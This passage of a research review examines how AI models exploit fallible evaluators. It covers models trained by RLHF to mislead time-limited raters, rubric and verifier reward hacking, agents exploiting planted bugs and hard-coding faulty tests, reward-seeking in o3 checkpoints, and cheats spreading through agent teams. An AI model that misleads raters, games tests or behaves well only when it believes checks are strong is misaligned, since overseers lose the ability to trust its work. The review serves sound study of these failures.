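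Courts can limit such differences with tools such as appeals, precedents and records of what legislators intended. He and colleagues found no comparable safeguards in Constitutional AI, and tested two substitutes on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The substitutes were rewriting ambiguous rules until judges disagreed less about them, and telling the judges how to interpret the rules. Both made a panel of judges more consistent.

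But consistent judges can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that models and evaluators that develop together may end up with the same blind spots. Training also follows the judges' decisions rather than the written principles, so if all the judges misread a principle in the same way, the model will learn their mistake.

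## What models learn from evaluators that make mistakes

Researchers have studied how models learn the mistakes of human raters, AI graders and automatic tests. Some of their experiments give better evidence than others about whether the evaluator's limited capacity causes these mistakes.

### Raters with a few minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with people. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

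In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Raters had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. The correct answers came from earlier readers who had no time limit. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own inputs. The benchmark's tests, 34 per problem on average, determined whether the program was correct.

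Wen and colleagues used stand-ins for the raters during training. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers and a specialised one trained on people's judgements of arguments about the stories. In a pilot study for the programming task, raters tried only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest benchmark tests and 0 otherwise.

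Training barely improved how often the models were right, but raters approved their answers more often and made more mistakes.

| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, specialised reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Raters' mistakes, before and after training | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

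The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the questions were no harder after training. With the specialised reward model, raters were then wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

On the programming task, raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's code was harder to read and had fewer helper functions, so raters had to rely on those tests. Some of its incorrect programs passed every test a rater wrote, although training had never used the raters' tests. On the reading task, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

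An evaluator with enough time to run all 34 tests would have rejected the incorrect programs, so under the unlimited-capacity test the model was exploiting the enforcer. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests that errors in the reward taught the models to mislead. The study doesn't show how much the time limit mattered, because it didn't vary how much time raters had. Wen and colleagues also list as a limitation that they didn't test more and less capable raters.

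### The dispute over the reading task

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) inspected the code and found that the reward models in the reading task scored each argument without the story, given only the question and the two possible answers. The model in training received only about the first 480 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that this was too little to determine the answer in 86 to 88 percent of cases. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

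They then gave the full story to both models, switched to a newer language model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, but in the original it had gone from about 52 to about 50 percent.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information on purpose, since real raters can't check everything either. Limiting what the evaluator sees is a reasonable way to imitate a hurried rater. But the reply is a weaker reason for hiding most of the story from the model in training, because a model that can't work out the right answer can learn little except how to sound right, however good its evaluator is.

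Another run kept the newer model and the new prompts but hid the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but Chandna and colleagues no longer found reward hacking, which they defined as reward rising while accuracy falls. The original fall in accuracy therefore depended on details of the setup. However, a model that earns more reward while still guessing may be reward hacking under the looser definition, which doesn't require the true result to get worse.

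The critique weakens the reading result more than the programming result. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. This is a flaw, but most of the problems were intact. Chandna and colleagues also reran only one of the three setups, and without human raters, so they haven't shown that people would recognize the repaired model's wrong answers. They accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

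### Training on a list of criteria

Some AI graders work from a rubric, a list of scoring criteria written for each question. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the grader makes mistakes. In their data every criterion has a positive weight w, and the reward is

R = (sum of the weights of the criteria the grader credits) / (sum of all the weights)

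Suppose the grading criteria for a question about chest pain give 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for saying when to call an ambulance and why, and 2 for mentioning a drug's side effects. An answer that does everything except explain why to call should score 0.7. A careless grader credits the second criterion anyway and gives the answer a score of 1.

Mahmoud and colleagues mainly trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Some runs used the cheap GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but much more expensive to run. To find the graders' mistakes, they gave the same answers and rubrics to a panel of three stronger models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel's verdicts had no effect on training.

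Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak grader, the share of new credits that were wrong, weighted by importance, rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. The weak grader's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off.

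This share can rise even if the number of wrong credits stays the same, because the model may have fewer real improvements left to make. Either way, by the end of training the panel saw no progress in most of what the weak grader counted as new progress. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), showed much the same rise on medical questions. They did better work overall but still learned the grader's mistakes.

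With the strong grader, the share of credits that were wrong stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. The strong grader gave about a seventh as many wrong credits in total as the weak one. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong grader kept its gain to the end.

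Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, in both subjects and throughout training. About a third of the mistakes came from crediting a criterion when the answer met only part of it, as in the chest pain example. Another third came from giving credit for something the answer only implied, and the rest from accepting an answer that was merely on roughly the right topic.

Because the rubrics and training settings stayed the same, this comparison is close to the unlimited-capacity test. It is good evidence that a better evaluator leaves less to exploit. But the two graders differ in more than capacity, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be chance. The panel can also be wrong. On other answers, the strong grader agreed with human experts about as well as the panel did, so some of the strong grader's credits that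 were counted as wrong may have been right. The weak grader was only about four to six points lower on the same 100-point measure, which suggests that a fairly small difference in average accuracy can become a large one once a model trains against the grader.

### What a better grader did not fix

Even a grader that applies a rubric perfectly can reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model trained under the strong grader with the same model before training. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

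They rated the trained model about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but nearly three points lower for conciseness and about one point lower for both relevance and factual correctness. Using the strong grader instead of the weak one still reduced the loss in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95, and in science from 1.65 to 0.31.

The rubrics explain much of this, though the evidence is a correlation. About 90 percent of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent to things it should avoid or get right. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The multitask theorem would predict this when a score covers only some qualities, and this behavior is a case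 of exploiting the wording.

HealthBench can't show whether the answers really improved, because it also scores answers against rubrics. Its physicians gave more weight to errors and omissions than the training rubrics did, but about three-quarters of the weight still went to what an answer contains. A model can therefore score higher on HealthBench while careful readers like its answers less.

### How acceptance can rise while correctness falls

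Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this kind of divergence occurs. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training against a pass-or-fail verifier. In their analysis, the verifier accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, and it doesn't change during training. Every answer is then correct, an accepted error or a rejected error. Here is an invented count for 100 answers:

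| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 30 | 20 |
| Accepted errors | 30 | 75 |
| Rejected errors | 40 | 5 |
| All accepted answers | 60 | 95 |

The developers see only the bottom row. The reward has risen from 0.60 to 0.95, and the model has become worse at its job.

If p is the share of answers the verifier accepts and q is the share of those that are errors, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Over a short stretch of training, it falls when

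p × (rise in q) > (1 − q) × (rise in p)

The right side is the model's gain from the verifier accepting more answers, and the left side is its loss from a larger share of those answers being wrong. If the verifier's acceptance rate rises from 60 to 62 percent while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 50 to 53 percent, accepted correct answers fall from 30 to about 29 percent of all answers.

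One reason the errors' share can grow is that training strengthens whatever it samples and rewards, so a common accepted error gets more reinforcement than a rare correct answer. In the simplest case, where the model has one adjustable preference for each of the three kinds of answer, Moya and colleagues' condition is that errors become more common relative to correct answers only if they already make up more than half of what the verifier accepts.

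The second reason is that real models use the same parameters for all their answers. Suppose correct answers sound more confident than rejected ones, and accepted errors sound more confident still. Training that favours accepted answers will make the model more confident, which moves it past the correct answers towards the accepted errors. This can happen even when accepted errors are uncommon at first. Training can also move the model away from accepted errors, if the trait that distinguishes correct answers from rejected ones also distinguishes them from accepted errors.

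In a small simulation, how correctness changed depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. At 10 percent, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30 percent, it rose and then fell, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation. At 50 percent, it fell from the beginning.

Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace a row of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. Before this training, the researchers taught the model a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers the verifier would accept, and wrong answers it would reject. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to new questions, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The researchers designed the hint and the earlier training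 to make hacking easy, so the results don't measure how often ordinary training goes this badly wrong. They do show that a model can earn close to the maximum reward while getting almost every answer wrong.

### Identical records, different results

Moya and colleagues prove that developers can't detect the problem by studying the training logs if the verifier's verdicts are the only information about correctness.

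To see why, suppose two companies train the same model on the digit task with the same verifier. The first company needs only the last two digits to be right, so every answer the verifier accepts is correct for its purposes. The second needs the whole row to be right. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both cases, so with the same random choices the two runs produce the same answers, scores and adjustments at every step. If the verifier accepts 95 answers in 100 by the end of training, the first company has 95 correct answers, and the second may have only 20. Any alarm based on those answers, scores and adjustments that goes off for the second company must also go off for the first, where nothing is wrong.

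No automatic correction based only on these logs is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers, because an error for one company may be a correct answer for the other. A penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't guarantee this either. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty keeps training beneficial, but their proof relies on how closely the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and the logs don't contain that information.

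Despite the theorem, a person who knows what the company needs can read a few of the logged answers and see that the early digits are wrong. Like an audit, this adds information about correctness that more logging of the verifier's verdicts can't provide.

### Errors a model can repeat

An evaluator that makes mistakes at random is much less dangerous than one that makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a grader misjudges one in five answers at random. Correct answers then earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2. The training signal is weaker, and training may need more examples, but it still favours correct answers.

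Suppose another grader is right about 95 percent of answers but always accepts a wrong answer that cites an official-sounding report. It is more accurate than the first grader, but a model can get a reward of 1 every time by making up a report. If this is easier than solving the problem, training will probably teach the model to do it. Volkswagen exploited a similar regularity in the regulators' laboratory tests. If an inspector overlooks things at random, a company can't predict what the inspector will miss.

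The verifiers in Moya and colleagues' analysis make only repeatable errors, because they always give the same verdict on a given answer to a given question. Mahmoud and colleagues' graders also seem to make many repeatable errors, judging by how stable the types of mistake were. Random errors would not consistently favour answers that meet half of a criterion.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found a similar pattern in an AI judge that decided whether models had correctly reported their own hidden behaviours. The judge marked reports as correct about 25 percent more often than a majority of human raters did. The paper's author and two AI raters also agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the judge, which suggests that the judge was consistently lenient rather than noisy. Nobody trained a model against this judge, so we don't know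 whether one would have learned to exploit it. To do so, a model would have to come across the error during training and be able to reproduce it.

Wrongly accepted answers can do harm even when a model isn't searching for them. *ContextRL* (2026) reports an experiment in which models learned by imitating 50,000 accepted answers to questions about images and text. The researchers varied the share of answers that reached the right result through faulty reasoning, from none to 30 percent. As that share rose, performance fell on most benchmarks, especially on two that test mathematical reasoning. Because the researchers varied the errors, the experiment is direct evidence that an evaluator's errors cause damage, though it doesn't show why an evaluator made them.

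### Coding agents and weak checks

Software tests can make repeatable errors too, because they cover only the inputs their writer thought of. Moya and colleagues cite an experiment with the same weakness, in which models were supposed to infer a general rule from labelled examples. After training, the models often listed each example's label instead of inferring a rule. The verifier accepted these lists because it checked only whether the answer labelled those examples correctly.

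*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The report describes leading models that exploited visible tests or the evaluation software instead of completing the task. The survey treats these cases as examples from particular tasks, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models exploit flaws, though it used planted flaws instead of faulty tests. Twelve language models played text games through a mock file system like the ones coding agents use. Some games came with a bug in their source code, and others with a file that contained the solution. Because the researchers had planted the flaws, their software could record every use of one without relying on a judge. Over runs of three games, models exploited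 the bug 35 percent of the time on average and read the solution 13 percent of the time. A model's rate for one kind of flaw poorly predicted its rate for another.

Five of the models also played puzzles at several levels of difficulty, and most exploited the flaws more often as the puzzles got harder. The check on the result was equally weak at every level, so its limits alone can't explain the increase. Becker's inequality is a natural explanation, since a shortcut saves more when the honest route is long or likely to fail. Telling the models not to hack reduced the rate but didn't eliminate it. When a model played ten games in a row and remembered them all, it often took several games to find the solution file, but after using it once it almost always used it again.

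The experiment shows what trained models do when a flaw is available and the score doesn't depend on how they won. Roth and colleagues didn't train any of these models, so the experiment can't show that weak checks taught them to look for flaws. A model that hacks when the instructions forbid it is exploiting an evaluator that can't detect the violation, but if the instructions give only the rules of the game, it is less clear that reading a file breaks any of them.

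### Whether limited capacity is the cause

An evaluator's mistake doesn't by itself show a shortage of time or attention. The evaluator may have misunderstood the criterion, or its developers may have given it the wrong information, as the reading experiment's code did. Ulurmak and Kurban warn against identifying a mechanism from its symptoms alone. In a 2026 position paper, *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues similarly argue that vague concepts, fragile data sets and too few causal interventions have led researchers to read too much into models' behaviour. Fluri co-wrote both this paper and the critique of the reading experiment, so the two aren't entirely independent.

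The clearest test would be to train the same model several times with the same written rule and the same evaluator, varying only how much the evaluator could check. For example, human raters could have three minutes to check in one run and thirty in another. The rubric study is a partial version of this test. It changed the evaluator as a whole, so it doesn't show which of the evaluator's limits mattered.

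*OSReward* (2026) varied an evaluator's capacity more directly, though without training a model against it. It tested AI judges that use screenshots to decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. In one test, 88 percent of the judges' errors came from accepting failed attempts. The share of failed attempts they accepted rose from 20 to 37 percent on tasks of more than 16 steps. *OSReward* attributes this to the judges seeing only the last five screenshots, which can't confirm that an agent did everything a long task required.

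If so, we would expect more screenshots to help. But in a separate test, changing the number of screenshots moved each judge's accuracy by only two or three percentage points, in no consistent direction. Letting the judges reason before they answered helped every judge, but by at most 2.8 points, and the strongest gained only 0.4. Nine screenshots may still be too few for a long task, and an average over all tasks could hide an improvement on the long ones. The screenshots may also have shown what went wrong without the judges recognising it, in which case adding more would help little unless the judges understood them better.

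## Whether models aim at the evaluator's approval, and how cheating spreads among agents

A model can benefit from an evaluator's mistakes without any concept of an evaluator. If a verifier checks only the last two digits of an answer, training strengthens the model's habit of getting those two right, whether or not the model can identify why this raises its score. Another model might infer what the verifier checks and write its answers accordingly. The two models could get identical scores, but only the second would change its behaviour if it inferred that the verifier checks the first two digits instead.

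*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, calls the second kind of behaviour reward-seeking. The paper defines this as the degree to which a model represents its evaluator and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the evaluator rewards. A model may do this on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. The definition applies whether the model pursues approval for its own sake or only so that its developers won't modify it.

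A habit learned from one faulty test is mostly a problem on similar tests, but a reward-seeking model can look for weaknesses in an evaluator it has not encountered before. Reward-seeking is also harder to correct, because the model gets full reward whenever it correctly guesses what the evaluator prefers. If developers penalise a bad behaviour, the model may learn only that this evaluator disapproves of it, and then avoid it just during tests, much as Volkswagen's cars limited their emissions when they were being tested.

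### Changing what a model believes

Some models write openly about their evaluators. In one case that Højmark and colleagues describe, a user asked for an odd number, but data included with the request showed that the evaluator rewarded even ones. The model deliberately gave an even number. Written reasoning is an unreliable measure, though, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and what it writes often has no clear connection to what it does next.

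A more direct test is to change the model's belief about what the evaluator prefers and see whether its behaviour changes. Stating the preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the test. When the researchers tried this on GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict between the evaluator's and users' preferences as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

They therefore used further training to add the beliefs. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, memos and news articles, set in a world where the belief is true. The documents described what someone prefers, not how AI models behave, because the model being trained could have copied any behaviour they described.

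Early attempts failed because models generalised from one authority to another. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. A model that wants to help its users could reason the same way about an evaluator's preferences. To rule this out, the researchers gave the evaluator and another authority opposite preferences, and trained a second copy of the model with the preferences swapped. The measure is

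R(evaluator wants f, users want the opposite) − R(evaluator wants the opposite, users want f)

where R is the share of answers with feature f. Suppose a model uses double quotation marks in 80 percent of its programs when the evaluator wants them and users don't, and in 30 percent when the preferences are swapped. The gap is 50 percentage points in the evaluator's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap.

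To check the method, the researchers applied it to three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please evaluators, one users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version had learned to please.

### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested saved stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

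| Stage of training | Evaluator rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Evaluator rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late model broke its promise about as often after reading the documents in the first condition as it had before, so those documents didn't make it dishonest. In the second condition, it nearly stopped breaking its promise after learning that the evaluator rewarded honesty. At the early stage, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, probably because they all mention honesty so often. That effect should be similar in both conditions, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

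The researchers also tested three coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the evaluator's advantage over other authorities grew during training, though the strength of this trend varied a good deal from test to test. When the researchers instead set two other authorities against each other, such as users and European law, the gap changed little, so the model late in training hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general.

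Training on reward hacking seems to have a similar effect. The average gap in the evaluator's favour was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to cheat on tests. Højmark and colleagues cite a different kind of evidence from Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to counteract its representation of the evaluator, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. A model that had only picked up habits that earned reward shouldn't depend on such a representation.

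The o3 result is good evidence that reward-seeking can grow during training, but it comes from a single training run for capabilities, with no safety training, and doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The tests mostly involve coding, where models often get clear signs of what is being scored. In some tests, the models seldom recalled the beliefs they had been taught, which could hide reward-seeking. The researchers matched the documents about the evaluator to the others for length and variety, but the evaluator documents might still have been more persuasive in some way the researchers missed.

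The effect may not be general either. The LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training against verifiers. The effect didn't appear. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that this kind of training won't always produce a reward-seeker.

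Where the effect does exist, AI training looks more like law enforcement in one respect, because threats and promises can work on the model. The late o3 model changed its behaviour because of what it believed an evaluator would reward, as Al and Bob did when the enforcer announced whom it would punish. Developers could in principle deter such a model by credibly describing their checks, but they would also have to worry about what it does when it believes a check is weak.

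### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

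Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, split evenly among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 100 chances to earn a reward and become more common. With 500 kinds of task, it has two. A habit of working out what the evaluator checks can earn a reward in all 1,000 rounds either way, so more varied training favors this habit over narrow tricks.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reaches the same hypothesis. In the model, reward-seeking that is initially very rare can still come to dominate if training is varied enough. Plotting initial rarity against variety on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. So if reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor makes up for it.

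The van der Weij team tested its framework on several models and training methods, but the claim that variety favours reward-seeking is still a prediction. Careful reasoning and following the user's instructions also work across many tasks, so variety should favour them too. Reward-seeking gets more reward than following instructions only when the evaluator rewards something other than what the user asked for. How often that happens depends on how good the evaluators are, not just on variety.

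Even if the prediction is right, the motivation that spreads might not be a desire for reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least as plausible and carry different risks. The contrastive test can't distinguish these motivations when they all lead a model to do what its evaluator wants.

### How one agent's cheat reaches others

Agents often work in teams and read one another's code, so cheating can spread among them without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to write code for particular test inputs, and to report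 the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test, for example with a program that recognised the test's input and returned the expected wrong answer.

In most of the experiments, a program accepted code if it passed the visible tests. Anyone reading the code could have spotted the cheat, so by the unlimited-capacity test, these agents were exploiting the enforcer.

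Lone agents running gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

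From the second round on, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code. Of those who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid planted the cheats and varied their number.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
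| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may be part of the reason. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

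### Swamping or imitation

The rise in cheating in Vaid's experiment doesn't fit swamping, though swamping also feeds on itself. The automatic check marked every submission, and its verdict on one agent didn't depend on how many others had cheated. The first cheat also had by far the largest effect, whereas swamping lowers a violator's risk only once there are more violators than punishments.

Many agents still cheated after seeing a cheat punished or rejected. In one experiment, copying fell from 96 percent to 68 percent when the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats (34 percent) cheated themselves. It is hard to say how much of this the rejected cheats caused, since gpt-5.6-luna's rate without any cheat in view ranged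 from 0 to 44 percent across the experiments, but agents that were weighing their chances of punishment should still have been deterred more than this.

Vaid prefers an explanation based on permission, in which an accepted cheat shows agents what the group tolerates. Agents were much more likely to copy the same code when the record marked it as accepted, and some gave the acceptance as their reason. Vaid also looked inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for a pattern of activity that appears when someone tells the model that cheating is allowed. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is having that permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this result adds little support for the explanation.

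An accepted cheat also shows other agents how to pass the faulty test, which every honest program fails. This would explain why rejected cheats still spread. When lone agents saw a working cheat as code with no author, the number who cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. Saying that it came from an accepted teammate made no further difference.

Agents can also learn about the enforcer from the record. If the check accepted a teammate's cheat, it will probably accept another. In terms of Becker's inequality, the agent's estimate of the chance of punishment becomes lower and more accurate, but the chance stays the same, whereas swamping would change it. Agents may also learn from the record that honest work is failing. When the record held only the failed programs of six honest teammates, 14 percent of agents cheated, even though they had no cheat to imitate and nobody's permission. None cheated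 when the record was empty.

Imitation and inference about the check therefore explain these results better than swamping does. The experiments don't show that agents are immune to swamping, because none of them limited the number of penalties. To test this, researchers could tell agents that an auditor can punish only ten cheaters, then vary how many other agents are cheating without showing those agents' code.

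### How far cheating spread

Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on their next problem, even when its record was empty. In the same conversation, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Most of the effect depended on the earlier conversation, which makes sense because the model itself had not changed.

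Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over the next three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the rest 2 percent. But on a second problem, all 3,055 submissions were honest, so one persistent cheat doesn't always lead others to cheat.

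The comparison between 44 and 2 percent is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records. Vaid planted one cheater but didn't otherwise choose which agents would have cheating neighbours. Agents in a part of the network where cheating had already spread may have differed in other ways, such as how many honest failures they had seen.

This problem is worse outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that appeared to pick up exploits from one another through a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have attracted agents inclined to cheat more than it led others to start. Vaid's planted records avoid this problem because the researcher chose which agents saw an example of cheating.

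Warnings from honest agents did more than rejection to stop the spread. With one cheat in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after two messages, 2 did. Warnings were less effective after the check had accepted the cheat. In another experiment, 82 percent of warned agents cheated in that case, compared with 20 percent when the cheat was unlabelled.

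### When nobody in a team checks

Teams can also do worse than single agents when nobody cheats. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which one to sacrifice.

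The researchers gave the task either to one agent or to a team of a manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. More capable models didn't have larger gaps on every task, though. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

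Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix it if they noticed. Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was 4 points, so these behaviours account statistically for 84 percent of the gap. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

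The 84 percent may be too high. An AI model read the transcripts to decide whether agents had tested the program, noticed harm or tried to fix it. The model had already been given the number of patients the program had missed. It had to support every positive finding with a quotation, but that number could still have affected where it looked for evidence.

An experiment gives firmer support. When the manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to edit anyone's part, the share of cases the team caught rose by 26 points on average. Most of the improvement again went along with more testing and fixing. A written statement of the safety requirements added 15 points without making agents check more, and seems to have worked by making each part of the program more cautious. Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help.

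The sepsis teams weren't exploiting an enforcer, since no program could have met both goals and the agents broke no rule in choosing between them. But an agent that could catch a teammate's mistake is a kind of enforcer, and these agents checked less when there were more of them. This matters for Vaid's experiments, where a model wrote the warnings from a fixed prompt and the agents didn't decide for themselves whether to speak up. In a real team, an agent that notices a cheat may leave the warning to someone else, and the check may have accepted the cheat by the time anyone sends a warning.

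## What helps a limited evaluator

The sepsis teams caught more patients once one programmer was responsible for the whole program. Model developers usually know that checking the model is their job, but they can't check every output thoroughly. They can choose more carefully which outputs to audit, help the evaluator, or train the model to care about what the score is meant to measure.

### What happens to a caught hack

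An audit is a costlier and more accurate check that developers apply to a selected share of cases. Suppose a cheap set of software tests gives a program a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Some of the passing programs are hacks, and the developers run a much fuller set of tests on a share p of the passing programs, picked at random. If they cancel the reward of each hack they catch, a hack earns on average

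(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p

This is more than a failed program earns unless the developers audit every pass. Even if they audit 90 percent, hacking still earns 0.1. It is like making thieves return what they stole without fining them. If a caught hack gets −1 instead, the average is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

and the gain disappears when the developers audit half of the passes.

Developers need fewer audits when the model can often solve the problem honestly. If honest attempts pass 40 percent of the time, the model earns 0.4 on average by being honest, so hacking earns it less once developers audit more than 30 percent of passes. Hard problems, where honest attempts rarely pass, need the most audits.

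Many training methods don't use these rewards directly. Group relative policy optimisation, a common one, has the model write several answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a model writes 16 programs, of which four are hacks that pass and twelve fail. The average reward is 0.25 and each hack's reward is 0.75 above that, so training makes hacks more likely.

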